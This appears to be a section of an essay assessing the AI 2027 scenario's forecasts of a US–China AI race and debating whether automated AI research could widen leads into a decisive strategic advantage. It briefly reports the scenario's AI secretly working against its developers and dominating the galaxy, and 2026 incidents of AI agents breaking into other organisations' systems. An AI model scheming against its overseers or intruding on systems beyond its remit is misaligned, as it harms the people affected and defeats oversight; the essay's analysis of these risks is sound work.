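The most detailed forecast of a US–China race is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the scenario predicts a race but does not endorse one.

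| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | CAISI put GLM-5.2, released in June, six months behind | Right |
| In mid-2026 Beijing commits fully to the race and starts nationalising AI research | Chinese companies still compete with one another, and no such programme is publicly known | Apparently wrong |
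| China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027 | No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation | Not due yet |
| In late 2027, with China two months behind, American leaders must decide whether to slow down | OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training for weeks in 2026, with much weaker systems | Not due yet |

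The correct forecast of a six-month gap is less impressive than it looks, because anybody who predicted in April 2025 that nothing much would change would have done about as well. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. The prediction about Beijing was bolder, and it seems to have failed. It also matters more to the argument, because it describes when China's leaders decide they have to race.

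If China did steal model weights, the theft would support the pessimists' view that leads are fragile. But if China could run the stolen model and not improve on it, it would be a weaker rival than if it had caught up through its own research.

*AI 2027* has one ending with a slowdown and one without, so neither choice would prove it wrong. In the story, researchers find evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and a small committee decides what to do. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* says the "Slowdown" ending leads to a wonderfully beneficial AGI, while "Race" ends with AI dominating the galaxy. The pauses of 2026 were a little like the "Slowdown" ending, since some of them followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But they lasted only weeks, and the companies were not yet choosing whether to hand over their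 research to a superhuman AI.

### Who says the pessimists were right?

Very few writers seem to have claimed publicly that the narrow gap between American and Chinese models vindicates the pessimists. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) came fairly close in June, when he wrote of "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. His description is close to what the pessimists expected, but he doesn't present it as confirmation of their theory. He also noted that feared consequences such as unemployment had not yet appeared and might never appear.

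Others have used the same facts to support different conclusions. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the first system is immediately decisive, the United States may have no monopoly, just as it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb. The writer concludes that the race has no finish line, and is sceptical only of a decisive strategic advantage.

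The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip compares the relation between closed and open models to a rubber band, because open models catch up within months whenever the frontier moves ahead. It sees this as an opportunity for smaller countries, since those without frontier developers can still use strong AI, and calls it "the great equalizer, for now". A pessimist would describe the same pattern as dangerous capabilities spreading to ever weaker actors. Which description is better depends on what the models can do when they spread, not on how quickly they do so.

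### Leads at higher levels of AI

Yudkowsky's claim about competition concerns AI that could end the world, which no developer is known to have. Christiano's takeoff hasn't begun either, by his own definition, because the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. The close competition of 2024 to 2026 therefore came before the period they disagreed about. Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that steady progress up to some threshold might not continue past it, and a narrow lead might widen once that threshold is crossed.

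If leads widen again, the most likely reason is automated AI research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, the developer with the best ones may improve fastest. Rendall and colleagues think the use of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this. For now, most developers sell access to such agents, so their rivals benefit too. The leader would gain a bigger advantage if it kept its best models for its own research, especially over a follower with too few chips to run many copies of its own models.

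Even a large change of this kind might look small in the usual measurements. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both advance at the same speed. The leader then automates much of its research and doubles its speed, while the follower's speed stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old speed and the follower has made one. The follower now needs 18 months to reach the leader's current position, three times as long as before. But the leader passed the follower's current position only nine months ago, so the measured lag has risen from six months to nine.

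In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used a related idea to argue that even a gradual takeoff could let one project dominate. He was answering the view that there would always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that they would band together against it. He imagined a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, a six-month lead would be worth 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress, and an army with weapons from 50 years in the future might not need to worry much about a coalition.

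That arithmetic assumes the lead stays six months long. If spying, copying and imitation sped up as much as invention, the lead would shrink to between two and eighteen days and be worth no more than before. Within a few months of publishing the post, Kokotajlo realised that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed". He later explained this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and offered an improved version.

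If automation did widen the gap, the pessimists would have been wrong to expect short leads at the level that matters. That might not reassure them much. With a longer lead, a developer could spend more time on safety, but the same automation would be making its AI more powerful every week, so it would need to stop sooner to have any time for that work.
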